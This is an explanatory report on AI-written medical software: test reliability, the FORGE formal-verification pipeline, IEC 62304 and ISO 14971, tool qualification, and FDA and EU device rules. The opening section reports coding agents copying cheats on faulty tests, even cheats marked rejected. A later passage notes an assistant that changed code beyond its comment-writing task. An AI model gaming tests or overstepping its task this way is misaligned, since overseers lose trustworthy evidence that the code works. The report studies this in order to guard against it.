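Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from influencing agents that saw it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one cheat out of 172, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing the cheat, which the record nearly always marked as rejected. Cheating also carried over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, so starting a new session is an easy precaution.

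Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But relying on a brand would be risky. Vaid cites other researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

These percentages show that passing tests can be weaker evidence than it seems when the agent has access to the tests. They don't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tests, because every problem contained a test that honest code could not pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Someone reading the code would probably notice a special rule for 20 kg, as would anyone who ran all 981 weights against a table withheld from the agent.

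### A pipeline that proves AI-written code correct

A test checks one input at a time. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program satisfies a written specification, can cover every input at once. It used to need rare specialists. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system called FORGE that lets an AI agent write ordinary Java code and then checks it with three established proof tools. They aimed it at software for which "vibe coding" would otherwise offer no route to certification. It works in seven phases:

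1. People turn a description of the system into a numbered list of requirements.
2. Claude Code writes the program in five stages, from the overall structure down to the control logic, and records which requirement each part implements. A developer reviews each stage. Automatic checks then confirm that the program compiles, that requirements and code match up in both directions, and that the agent has avoided certain features of Java that the later phases can't handle.
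3. A tool converts the Java text into structured data.
4. A script extracts a *state machine* from the data: a list of the modes the system can be in and the rules for moving between them.
5. Templates turn the extracted material into three mathematical descriptions, one for each proof tool.
6. The tools do the checking. Dafny checks each move between modes against conditions that must hold before and after it. FDR4 searches the whole state machine for places where it would get stuck or loop forever. Isabelle proves that some action is always available and that certain conditions never break. An audit then looks for proofs that prove nothing.
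7. If anything fails, the system translates the failure into an instruction about the Java code, gives it to the agent, and repeats the process.

Wei and colleagues tried it on three control systems from published sources.

| System | What it does | Requirements | Lines of Java | Verified after a single attempt | Verified with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRanger | Drives a small robot and turns it away from obstacles | 23 | 221 | 0 of 10 runs | 5 of 5 runs |
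| Last Response Engine | Overrides an underwater vehicle's operator to avoid collisions | 51 | 613 | 0 of 10 runs | 5 of 5 runs |
| Chemical Detector | Steers a robot toward a gas leak, using two cooperating controllers | 81 | 618 | 0 of 10 runs | 5 of 5 runs |

With feedback, every run succeeded within two or three rounds, and the checking took about one to 15 minutes. To find out whether the proof tools were responsible, Wei and colleagues ran the process 15 more times without showing the agent the tools' results. The agent kept working until the code compiled and passed the earlier checks. All 15 programs then failed at least one of the three tools, but a vibe coder would have seen them run with no sign of a problem.

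The tools caught different faults. In the Chemical Detector, one controller enters a final mode when its work is done. In one version, the agent left that mode empty, so nothing could happen in it. Dafny and FDR4 accepted this, but Isabelle could not complete its proof that some action is always available. After the agent added an idle step, the proof succeeded. The empty mode was harmless in the running program, so this is better evidence that the tools differ than that Isabelle prevented an accident.

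More worryingly, some of FORGE's templates at first produced conditions that were trivially true, and the tools passed them without proving anything. Someone who saw only the word "verified" could not have told these empty proofs from real ones. Wei and colleagues added the audit because of this problem.

FORGE is a convincing but narrow demonstration. All three systems are controllers that react to events, of the kind the extraction script was tuned for, and Claude wrote all the code. The properties FORGE proved also fall short of showing that the robot is safe. The biggest gap lies between phases 2 and 5, because the tools check a mathematical description extracted from the Java, and nobody has proved that the description always behaves as the Java does. Wei and colleagues say that FORGE produces material for a human assurance engineer to review, "not evidence to be trusted unexamined".

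It also isn't vibe coding as this report uses the term, although Wei and colleagues call it that. People wrote 155 requirements for the three systems, which Wei and colleagues describe as a non-trivial effort, and developers reviewed the code at each stage. A nurse who types one sentence into a chatbot does neither, so the proof tools would have almost no requirements to check her program against.

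### What a proof leaves open

The specification for the dose calculator could be a single line: for every weight w above zero, the program shows 15 × w milligrams. A modern proof tool could prove in moments that the program meets it. But the proof doesn't check that the weight was entered in kilograms. If someone enters a 20 kg child's weight in pounds, as 44, the program shows 660 mg, which meets the specification but is 2.2 times the correct dose.

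A better specification would require a unit. For a weight in pounds, the program would have to show 15 × 0.4536 × w, so 44 lb would give 299 mg. The proof would then rule out the original error, but only because somebody thought of pounds before writing the specification. The specification would still have gaps. For example, a teenager who weighs 80 kg would get 1,200 mg, more than the usual 1,000 mg maximum for an adult. A proof tool can't detect the missing upper limit, because the program does what the specification requires.

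Littlewood and Strigini saw the basic limit of proof as its reliance on a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. A proof about the Therac-25's software could have ruled out the mismatch between the beam and the turntable, but it could not have prevented the overloaded instruments from giving false dose readings.

A web page has the same problem on a smaller scale. A colleague trained in Germany might type a baby's weight of 7.5 kg as "7,5". If the browser drops the comma before the proven formula receives the number, the calculator will use a weight of 75 kg. If staff have to choose "kg" or "lb" from a menu, some will sometimes choose wrongly. No theorem about the program rules out that mistake, so the ward would still need to watch people use it.

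### Would better provers make reading the code unnecessary?

AI systems that write proofs have improved quickly. Wei and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models produced a fully verified program for about one problem in 161, but newer models do better than the ones it tested, so an argument that depends on provers staying weak would soon be out of date. A more useful question is what would be left for a reader to find if an AI prover could prove any true statement about a program in a second.

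If a sound tool has proved that the output is 15 × w for every weight w, a programmer who reads the formula line by line adds almost no further assurance of that property, and is more likely than the tool to overlook something. Littlewood and Strigini allowed in 1993 that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, although they thought no such problems existed yet. Multiplying a weight by 15 is a reasonable candidate now.

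But a proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. The calculator could satisfy its specification and still send each child's name to an outside server, or leave the last patient's weight in the box when the next patient arrives. Specifications rarely list everything a program must not do. A person who reads the code can notice behavior that nobody thought to forbid. A hospital could also run the program in a sandbox that can't contact other sites, and a traceability check would flag code that no requirement explains.

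Somebody also has to read the specification. If the AI writes it from the nurse's request, it will probably have the same omission. In *Vibe Coding Needs Vibe Reasoning*, Mitchell and Shaaban (2025) argue for running formal checks alongside vibe coding, but accept that specifications written by a model may not match what the person meant. They propose showing the user each rule in plain language, with an explanation of its effects, so that the user can approve, reject or change it.

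Their prototype for Claude Code handles a simpler kind of rule. In one example, an online shop adds a new order status, "shipped", but the code that displays statuses has no entry for it. The program still runs, but shipped orders don't show up correctly. The prototype adds a line that stops the program from compiling until it covers every status. A drug chart that gained a "paused" status could go wrong in the same way, and a check like this would catch the error without anyone reading the code.

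In plain language, the calculator's rule might be "Accepts any number above zero and treats it as kilograms." A children's pharmacist who couldn't follow 400 lines of Python would understand that sentence, and would probably ask what happens when a parent gives the weight in pounds. But when a nurse vibe codes a tool on a night shift, nothing in the process ensures that a pharmacist sees the rule.

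## What medical software standards ask of AI-written code

A company that makes medical device software can't leave it to chance whether a pharmacist sees that rule. Such companies usually follow IEC 62304, an international standard for developing and maintaining medical software, and auditors check that they do. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in 2006 and amended it in 2015. Whether the nurse's dose calculator counts as a medical device is a legal question, but a hospital could apply the standard to it either way.

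Under IEC's *Medical device software* (2006), a manufacturer complies by carrying out the activities listed for software of that risk, and an auditor checks this by inspecting the records. The standard doesn't cover validation of the finished device, even if the device consists only of software. A nurse who writes software could therefore meet the standard without ever watching a colleague type in a weight. Other standards cover that kind of testing, including IEC 62366-1 on usability.

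### From plan to release

The manufacturer takes the software from idea to release in eight activities. It writes a plan and then the requirements. It designs the architecture, which is how the software is divided into parts and how they connect, and then designs each part in detail. Programmers write and check each part, combine the parts and test them together, and then test the whole system against the requirements. Before release, the manufacturer records any known faults and archives the exact version.

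Throughout, the manufacturer also manages risks, tracks which version of every component is in use, investigates reported problems and maintains the software after release. IEC considers maintenance as important as development because many incidents come from servicing and bad updates. Each time the nurse asks an agent to change the software, she has to work out what the change could affect, repeat the tests and record a new version.

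AAMI's *Medical device software* (2016), the American edition of the standard, explains that manufacturers may choose the order of their work and how to divide it. Somebody has to complete each task, but no rule covers who or what writes the code.

### Managing risk under ISO 14971

IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to follow ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices. ISO 14971 defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer lists the hazards and traces how each could lead to a hazardous situation and then to an injury. It estimates each risk and compares it with limits set in advance. If a risk exceeds those limits, the manufacturer reduces it, then checks that its measures work and create no new dangers. It judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it keeps collecting reports after release in case its estimates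 were wrong.

Misleading information counts as a hazard if it could lead staff to give the wrong treatment, so a wrong dose from the calculator counts. Suppose the ward uses the calculator 40 times a day, one weight in 50 is entered in pounds instead of kilograms, and staff notice nine out of ten of the resulting errors. About 29 times a year, a child would get more than double the right dose, which no ward would accept.

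Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer should first try to design a danger out, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and instructions last. The calculator could take the weight straight from an electronic scale that reports only kilograms, so that nobody types it. If that is impractical, it could require a unit and an age, and stop when the weight is implausible for the age. A label beside the weight box is the weakest option, though the nurse would probably ask for it. The ward would also have to check whether these measures create new risks. If an alert appears for every heavy child, staff will learn to dismiss it, as the Therac-25's operators did with its frequent error messages.

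### Safety classes A, B and C

The manufacturer assigns the software a safety class based on the worst harm it could contribute to. In doing so, the manufacturer assumes that the software will fail, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate how often it would.

IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), the amendment that sets the current rules, defines three classes. Class A covers software that cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or whose risk is acceptable once the manufacturer takes account of safeguards outside the software. In class B, the risk is unacceptable even with those safeguards, but any resulting injury would not be serious. In class C, the risk is also unacceptable, and the software could contribute to death or serious injury. An injury is serious if it threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. Software must meet the class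 C rules until it is classified.

Several days of doubled paracetamol doses can destroy a child's liver, so the calculator starts in class C. Only safeguards outside the software can lower the class, such as separate hardware, an independent program or a hospital procedure. A menu for choosing pounds or kilograms makes the calculator safer but leaves its class unchanged. If having a pharmacist work out every dose independently made the risk acceptable, the calculator would drop straight to class A, because the pharmacist makes an overdose less likely but no less severe.

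That gives a ward a strong incentive to claim that a pharmacist checks everything. But the calculator is in class C every night if the pharmacist goes home at six, and it is also in class C if the pharmacist checks the dose by opening the same web page.

| Record | Classes | What it would contain for the calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Development plan | A, B, C | Who does what, how they control changes, and which AI agent and model they use |
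| Risk management file | A, B, C | The danger of weights in pounds, the measures against it, and the safety class |
| Requirements | A, B, C | The units and weights it accepts, the dose per kilogram, the maximum dose, and what it shows if the weight is missing |
| Architecture | B, C | How the form, the formula and the display connect, and what they need from the browser |
| Checks of each part and of the parts together | B, C | Results for all 981 weights against the pharmacist's table, and proof that "7,5" doesn't reach the formula as 75 |
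| Detailed design | C | A description of each part precise enough for a programmer to write it correctly |
| System test record | A, B, C | Expected and actual results, faults found, version, equipment, test tools, date, and the person responsible |
| Release record | A, B, C | Known faults, the version number and an archived copy |
| Problem and change records | A, B, C | What staff reported, what changed as a result, and which tests somebody repeated |

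The records for a page this small might come to ten or twenty pages. Manufacturers can choose the format, and an AI system could draft them all in minutes. Deciding what the nurse's one-sentence prompt left open, such as the maximum dose, would take longer.

For classes B and C, the 2015 amendment also requires the manufacturer to identify the kinds of defect that its programming technology tends to introduce, and to document evidence that they don't create an unacceptable risk. A manufacturer could reasonably count a coding agent as part of that technology. Its list of defects would then include security flaws that ordinary tests miss, tests that repeat the code's mistakes, and gaps in the requirements that the agent filled without flagging them.

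### The next edition

IEC is working on a second edition of the standard, but it will not be published soon. The Johner Institute, which advises medical device manufacturers, reported in July 2026 that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and was preparing another. The institute expects the final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. An earlier attempt was withdrawn around the start of 2022. Critical Software, which sells help with the standard, tells customers that the text is "effectively settled" and that publication is close. The Johner Institute's account is more plausible because it describes the drafting stages that remain.

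The draft replaces the three classes with two levels of rigor. Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and Level II to classes B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) adds that IEC's design specification reserves Level I for software that cannot contribute to a hazardous situation. If the final version keeps that wording, a pharmacist's check would no longer qualify the calculator for the lowest level. The draft also extends the standard from medical devices to all health software, which would cover many ward handover lists.

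The new edition of IEC 62304 will include little about AI. Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* calls this a deliberate choice, and in the July 2026 working draft AI appears only in an annex that adds no requirements. The annex covers health software that contains AI, such as a program that reads scans, not ordinary software that an AI system wrote. ISO/TS 24971-2, a June 2026 supplement to ISO 14971 on machine learning, also covers software that contains AI and adds no new process, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026).

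For years to come, manufacturers will have to fit coding agents into the existing rules. They could treat an agent as a tool, a developer, or the supplier of a ready-made component.

### The agent as a tool

Manufacturers already have to validate many of the computer tools they use. ISO 13485, the standard for their quality management systems, requires them to validate software used in those systems before first use and, where appropriate, after changes, with effort proportionate to the risk. The FDA's guidance on computer software assurance, finalized in September 2025, describes a similar method for software used in production or in the quality system. The manufacturer defines what it will use the software for, considers whether a failure could make the product unsafe, chooses tests to match that risk and records the result. MedDeviceGuide's *IEC 62304 Medical Device Software Lifecycle*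 notes that IEC 62304 does not cover this validation. It is debatable whether the FDA's guidance covers an agent that writes the product's code, but manufacturers could use the same method for it.

The method works well for a tool with a narrow job and repeatable results. A manufacturer can test a label printer on every label it will print. But a coding agent writes whatever somebody asks for, it may answer the same request differently tomorrow, and its vendor can change the model at any time. Even if a manufacturer proved that an agent gets 98% of small programs right, it wouldn't know whether the agent got this calculator right.

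IEC 62304 requires the development plan to cover control of the software used to support development, whatever the safety class of the software being developed. A manufacturer will find this hard if it doesn't know which tools its programmers use. A survey of 785 developers, cited in Jama Software's *AI-Generated Code Risks*, found that a quarter of organizations prohibited AI coding assistants, but developers in most of those organizations used them anyway.

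### What aviation and cars add

Rules for aircraft and cars handle this problem better, because the proof they require for a tool depends on whether anyone would catch its errors later. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and DO-330, its companion on tools, a team must qualify a tool (formally demonstrate that it can be trusted) only if the tool replaces, reduces or automates a required step and the team doesn't check its output. An AI system that writes code needs no qualification if people fully verify the code.

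If nobody checks the code a tool writes for the most critical flight functions, the tool must meet the strictest of five qualification levels, which means developing it about as carefully as the flight software itself. No vendor could do that for a large language model, because nobody wrote its behavior down as requirements and traced them to code. The rules are less strict for a tool that only checks code, since it can miss an error but can't introduce one.

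ISO 26262 uses a similar test for cars. The team asks whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce a safety-related error or fail to detect one. If so, it judges how likely the rest of its process is to prevent or detect that error. If the team's confidence is high, the tool needs no qualification. If it is medium or low, the team must justify relying on the tool, for example by validating it or documenting its track record.

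For the calculator, the answer depends on the error. If a script compares all 981 weights with a pharmacist's table, an arithmetic mistake has almost no chance of getting through, so the ward has to trust the script instead of the agent's arithmetic. The script might skip every weight with a decimal point and still report success. A sandbox would stop a leak of children's names, which the comparison wouldn't reveal. A nurse who only looks at the screen has little chance of catching either error, so she would be relying on the agent to avoid both.

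The proof tools in FORGE raise the same issue. Wei and colleagues note that aviation and car standards accept formal methods as a supplement at the highest levels of criticality. An engineer who relies on formal methods still needs some assurance that the tools work, so the proofs that proved nothing were a serious fault.

### The agent as a developer

StarFish Medical's *What Is “Vibe Coding” and Should I Use It* argues that AI-written code should get the same checks as any other code. The company, which develops medical devices for clients, traces the code to requirements, reviews it, tests it for malfunctions and checks its security. Its developers discard any code they don't understand, even if it works. The company has seen an AI assistant that was asked only to write comments also reactivate an old variable that set the result of a calculation to zero.

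This approach fits IEC 62304 best, since the standard doesn't specify how to divide the work. The approach also excludes vibe coding, although the standard is less strict than StarFish. Under the standard, a manufacturer may verify part of a program by testing alone if it evaluates whether the tests are adequate. For class C software, the points to check include whether variables start with the right values. A calculator that still holds the last patient's weight has that kind of fault. Reading the code is the obvious way to look for it, but the right test or an automatic analyzer might also find it.

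An AI agent does not fit easily into a quality system, which relies on the manufacturer knowing what its staff are competent to do and training them when they fall short. A human programmer can explain a year later why a dose rounds down, but an agent asked in a new session has only the files to go on, and can give a convincing reason that nobody had at the time. Agents also produce code faster than people can read it, so a manufacturer that promises to review everything may end up recording reviews in which people mostly skimmed the code.

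Some responsibilities stay with people even if agents do nearly all the work. If an agent runs 30,000 system tests overnight, the test records must still identify the person responsible for running them.

### The code as SOUP

IEC 62304 uses the term "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP) for components that the manufacturer didn't develop under the standard. It covers generally available software made for other purposes, and older components without adequate development records. Operating systems, databases and libraries count, and a fragment of code from another project in the same company can too, according to Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304*. LIMSWiki's *IEC 62304* says the manufacturer has to identify each SOUP component, specify its requirements for the component, evaluate known faults and manage the risks. How much of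 this the manufacturer must do depends on the safety class.

Code that an AI agent writes today for a particular device is not software of unknown provenance (SOUP), because it is neither generally available nor previously developed. It may seem to fit the category because nobody recorded how the model arrived at it, but if missing records were enough, a manufacturer could avoid a developer's duties by keeping none. In 2015, IEC also added a note that a whole medical device software system cannot be SOUP, so a nurse who builds a calculator with AI can't put all of it in that category.

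The method also depends on other people having used the component. A manufacturer can look up the known faults of a popular database because thousands of organizations have run into them. Nobody else has used a function that an agent just wrote for a ward, so its empty list of known faults is no evidence that it is safe.

Libraries that the agent adds still belong in the SOUP category. An agent asked for a dose calculator might add a package for formatting numbers, and that package might determine how the calculator handles "7,5". The nurse probably wouldn't know the package was there, so an inventory of components would be useful even for a program this small.

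### "Wrap, don't rewrite"

Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) argues that a manufacturer with a working prototype can keep the code and build the missing evidence around it. The argument deserves an answer, even though Innolitics is a consultancy that sells this work, including software development, regulatory advice and an offer called "Guaranteed Clearance" (clearance is the FDA's permission to market certain devices).

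The argument is that no code complies with IEC 62304 by itself, whoever wrote it, because compliance depends on the evidence. The industry has also repeatedly been wrong to expect the FDA to reject new ways of working. Many people believed regulators required manufacturers to finish all the requirements before writing any code, but manufacturers who work in short cycles have won clearance, as have makers of programs without a screen for the user.

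Innolitics describes cardiologists who vibe code a program that looks for early heart failure in recordings from wearable sensors. The company would turn this hypothetical prototype into a device in five steps:

1. It writes down with the cardiologists what data the program accepts, what it produces and how accurate it must be.
2. It analyzes the hazards, such as corrupted data or a false alarm, and chooses measures against them.
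3. It builds a wrapper, which is code that rejects bad input, handles crashes and blocks results outside the expected range.
4. It lists the outside components, checks them for known security weaknesses and replaces the bad ones.
5. It tests the wrapper and the program together and links each requirement to a measure and a passing test.

The precedents are weaker evidence than Innolitics suggests. It counts 963 cleared software devices that use AI, but AI didn't necessarily write their code, and Innolitics doesn't present any of its examples as vibe coded. The article is also less permissive than its slogan. Innolitics calls for careful review of the prototype, and in its own projects it counts AI-written code as finished only after somebody has reviewed the changes and signed off on them, at which point the code is no longer vibe coded.

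### Is evidence added afterwards as good?

Some of the evidence can be produced after the code is written. Comparing all 981 weights with a pharmacist's table proves just as much after the agent has written the calculator, as does a formal proof or a study of how nurses use the page. IEC 62304 also has a route for assembling evidence late. The manufacturer examines reports from users, compares its records with those the standard requires, and decides which gaps are worth filling. At a minimum, it must have system test records. But this route is open only to software already legally on the market, which usually has a history of use to examine, unlike a new prototype.

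Late evidence is weakest for requirements. Jama Software, which sells a tool for managing requirements, points out that a model makes dozens of unrequested decisions whenever it writes a feature, such as what to do when a box is left empty. DO-178C calls requirements that arise during design "derived requirements". Developers must report them to the people assessing safety, but an agent usually records none of them.

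If somebody writes the calculator's requirements by studying the prototype, they will find that it accepts a number and treats it as kilograms. They may record that as a requirement and link it to the code and to a test, and the records would then be complete even though the calculator is dangerous. Taking a test's expected answers from faulty code is the same mistake. To avoid it, the nurse and the pharmacist could analyze the hazards before anyone looks at the prototype, and then compare the prototype with their analysis.

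Wrapping a prototype is even harder in Class C software. The prototype usually keeps the class of the whole system, so the manufacturer needs a detailed design for each part of the prototype. If nobody understands the code, someone has to infer the design from it and may document its mistakes as intended.

Wrapping is also much less appealing when the requirements are written independently, because an agent can write the code again. Innolitics warns that a traditional rewrite could delay a product by a year or more, but agents translated all of Bun in eleven days because its tests already existed. A rewrite could slightly change the cardiologists' results, so they would have to run both versions on the same recordings and investigate every difference. Rewriting the dose calculator would take minutes. Its team would keep the prototype as a sketch of what staff want and have an agent build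 the new version from the reviewed requirements.

### Would a wrapper catch the wrong dose?

A wrapper around the calculator might accept weights from 2 to 100 kg and block any dose above 1,000 mg. If a colleague types "44" for the 20 kg child, all three of Innolitics' safeguards miss the overdose, because the weight is in range, the program doesn't crash and the 660 mg dose is below the limit.

The dose limit catches some weights entered in pounds. The calculated dose exceeds 1,000 mg only if the number entered is above 66.7, and 66.7 pounds is about 30 kg, the average weight of a nine- or ten-year-old. The wrapper would therefore block the mistake for most teenagers but miss it for nearly all younger children. The cardiologists' program has the same weakness. A wrapper can reject a risk score of 140%, but a score of 5% for a patient whose heart is failing looks normal. Only a comparison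 with patients whose diagnosis is known would show how often the program makes that kind of error.

A wrapper that also checked the weight against the child's age would catch most of these errors, but someone would first have to analyze the hazard and realize that the calculator needed the age. It would still miss the error if a slight twelve-year-old who weighs 30 kg were entered as 66, because some twelve-year-olds do weigh 66 kg and the resulting dose of 990 mg is just under the limit. Taking the weight directly from the ward's electronic scale would prevent the error in both children.

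## When the law treats hospital software as a medical device

A ward that builds its own calculator has good reasons to do this work whatever the law requires, but a company has to do most of it if its product is a medical device. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, whether a product is a medical device depends mainly on its intended use, the purpose its maker offers it for. Whether a person or an AI system wrote the code makes no difference.

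### How intended use decides

American law defines a device as a product intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of an app that turns on a light. If the maker offers it for general lighting, it is not a device. If the maker promotes the same app to doctors for examining patients, its intended use is like that of an ophthalmoscope, the instrument doctors use to look into eyes.

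The FDA judges a product's intended use from its labels, its advertising, what the maker says or writes, and how the maker distributes it. The nurse's dose calculator has no packaging or advertising, so what she tells people matters most. Its purpose is education while she uses it to practice for her drug-calculation exam, but the purpose becomes treatment once she tells colleagues to use it for their patients.

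The nurse would also normally be the calculator's manufacturer. Under the FDA's policy, the manufacturer of a medical app is usually whoever came up with its specifications, even if they hired a developer to build it. Companies that only supply development tools are not manufacturers. The policy is older than vibe coding, but by the same reasoning the company behind the coding agent would not be the manufacturer.

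It makes sense for the law to rely on intended use, because almost anything in a hospital can contribute to an injury, including a spreadsheet or a telephone, and no regulator could approve every use of such things. A regulator can hold a company to its claims about what a product is for. This works less well for a tool that somebody made on a night shift and never described to anyone.

### The United States: what is not a device

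In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's policy lists many examples of software the agency does not regulate, including programs that manage doctors' shifts, schedule hospital rooms and beds, or work out billing codes. A simple log that patients use to record when they took their medicine is not a device either, so the nurse's migraine tracker raises no problem.

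Electronic health records are also outside the definition if they only store, transfer or display information and are certified under a federal program for health IT. A vibe coded ward handover list has no such certificate, but it might still count as a general tool for staff to exchange messages, which the FDA also does not regulate.

The most complicated exclusion covers clinical decision support, software that offers a clinician advice about a particular patient. The FDA updated its guidance on this twice in January 2026, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current version. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the full text, lists four conditions. The software is not a device if it meets all of them:

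1. It does not process medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a published guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

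The dose calculator meets the first two conditions, since a single weight is neither an image nor a signal. It fails the third because it shows one dose, and the FDA counts a specific treatment output as directing the clinician. Under the January update, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Doctors sometimes give less than 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, so it is debatable whether 300 mg is the only appropriate answer for a 20 kg child.

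The calculator fails the fourth condition more clearly. When a colleague types "44", the page shows only "660 mg". If it showed "15 mg/kg × 44 kg = 660 mg" and named the formulary the figure came from, she could see that the page had taken 44 as kilograms. The legal condition encourages a design that could catch this error.

A clinician can check the software's reasoning only if she has time. The FDA considers software for urgent decisions to fail the fourth condition, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. A calculator of adrenaline doses for a child in cardiac arrest would therefore be a device even if it showed how it calculated the dose.

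Whether the FDA regulates a program can depend on how urgent its prediction is. The agency does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It does intend to regulate the same program if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. At a public meeting in March, the FDA's Aneesh Deoras added that some 24-hour predictions might also go unregulated if the clinician has time to consider the reasons for them (*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA transcript, 2026).

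Whether software counts as a device also depends on who uses it. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers instead of professionals is a device. Deoras gave the example of a program that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from a meal, a blood glucose reading and expected exercise. However, the FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk software for patients, such as reminders to take medicine.

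American law takes the audience into account only by considering who reads the software's recommendation, because a professional can question it. A child who receives the dose is not a user, and the law relies on the nurse to protect the child.

### The United States: dose calculators and what they must show

The FDA is also more lenient with simple tools. *Step 7* of its online questionnaire for software makers covers calculations that medical schools teach and clinicians routinely use, such as body mass index or the Apgar score for newborn babies. The agency probably won't enforce its rules for these. A later question covers programs that analyze a particular patient and give a specific treatment output, such as a radiation dose, and the FDA probably will regulate those. The developer of a paracetamol calculator could honestly answer yes to both questions.

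Companies have sought permission for calculators much like the nurse's. *Picis Weight Based Dose Converter*, an entry in the US government's AccessGUDID device database, describes a program that calculates a patient's dose from their weight. Its FDA category is "Calculator, Drug Dose". According to Innolitics' *NDC · Calculator, Drug Dose*, the FDA has cleared 55 products in that category, including much more ambitious programs such as Glytec's Glucommander, which helps hospitals dose insulin.

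These calculators are in class II, the middle of the FDA's three device classes, which are separate from the safety classes A to C in IEC 62304. The maker of a class II device usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. One company did this for a weight-based calculator in a telemedicine system by comparing it with the Picis product. According to Innolitics, the company submitted only bench tests. Those are weak evidence about what a busy nurse will type.

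The submission must also document the software. The FDA's 2023 guidance sets two levels of documentation, basic and enhanced. A product needs the enhanced level if, without safeguards, a fault could pose a probable risk of death or serious injury. Several days of doubled paracetamol doses could cause such harm, so the calculator would probably need enhanced documentation.

At both levels, the maker must provide a description of the software, a risk analysis, the software requirements and an architecture diagram. It must also explain how it develops and maintains the software, or declare that it follows IEC 62304, and supply test results, a version history and a list of unfixed faults. The enhanced level adds the detailed design and fuller test records. If a device can connect to the internet, the maker normally has to list its software components, including any package that a coding agent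 added. None of these requirements forbids AI-written code, but someone has to know what the code contains to meet them.

Manufacturers must also run a quality system. Since February 2, 2026, the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* has incorporated ISO 13485, so the standard's requirement to validate software used in a quality system applies directly to American manufacturers. A company that uses a coding agent within its quality system has to consider this requirement.

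### Clinicians who build for their own practice

The FDA's policy exempts some clinicians from these duties. In its example, Dr. XYZ makes an app that records heart tracings through a phone and gives it to patients to use for 24 hours. If Dr. XYZ uses the app only in the practice, the FDA does not consider the doctor a manufacturer, so Dr. XYZ doesn't have to register with the agency, list the app or apply for permission. Other doctors in the same group practice can give the app to their patients too. The exemption ends if Dr. XYZ promotes the app to doctors in general.

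The policy lists physicians, dentists and optometrists. The law behind it covers practitioners licensed to prescribe or administer drugs or devices, so a nurse might qualify. It is less clear whether a large hospital resembles a group practice. If the nurse posted the calculator online and recommended it to children's nurses everywhere, she would struggle to argue that it was only for her own practice.

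The exemption is reasonable up to a point, because clinicians already answer to licensing boards for how they treat patients. But it doesn't require any evidence that the software works, and patients are exposed to its faults. Few clinicians could use the exemption when making an app meant months of work or hiring a programmer, but now any of them can make one in an evening.

### The European Union

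The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) also defines a device by its intended medical purpose. It sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and Rule 11 covers software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa, unless those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health (class IIb) or death or irreversible harm (class III). An independent organization must assess any product in class IIa or above before the maker can sell it.

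The dose calculator would be in at least class IIa, and a literal reading of the rule could put it in class III, since a large enough overdose can kill. The same calculator might not face enforcement in the United States. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the MDR, including its software rule, because manufacturers had complained that the rule put too many low-risk programs in the higher classes.

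Hospitals can avoid most of the MDR for devices they make and use themselves, under Article 5(5). MDCG's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) explains how. MDCG is a group of officials from the member states, and its guidance isn't legally binding. It confirms that the exemption can cover software that a hospital develops for its own staff to use on site. The hospital must meet these conditions:

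- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
- It justifies why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' needs, or meet them well enough.
- It meets the MDR's general safety and performance requirements, and publishes a declaration to that effect.
- It documents the design, manufacture, performance and intended purpose, and gives information to the authorities when they ask.
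- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.

The exemption therefore spares the hospital an outside assessment, but the hospital still has to do the safety work. The general requirements include managing the risk of user mistakes, so the hospital would have to address the risk that someone enters a weight in pounds. A nurse who shares a link with colleagues has met almost none of the exemption's conditions. For the exemption to apply, the hospital would have to adopt the calculator as its own.

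The market condition may be the hardest to satisfy. If a company already sells a suitable children's dose calculator, the hospital has to explain why its patients need a different one. MDCG excludes devices that hospitals make purely to save money. That could rule out one of the most common reasons for vibe coding a tool, the high price of the commercial version.

The exemption also would not cover the calculator if parents could open it at home, and the hospital could not give the program to a hospital in a different legal entity. Hospitals may share written procedures, however, because MDCG does not count a procedure as a device, even if it describes how to make one. One hospital could presumably send another its reviewed specification, and the second hospital's agent could build a new calculator from it. The second hospital would then have to meet every condition and do its own tests.

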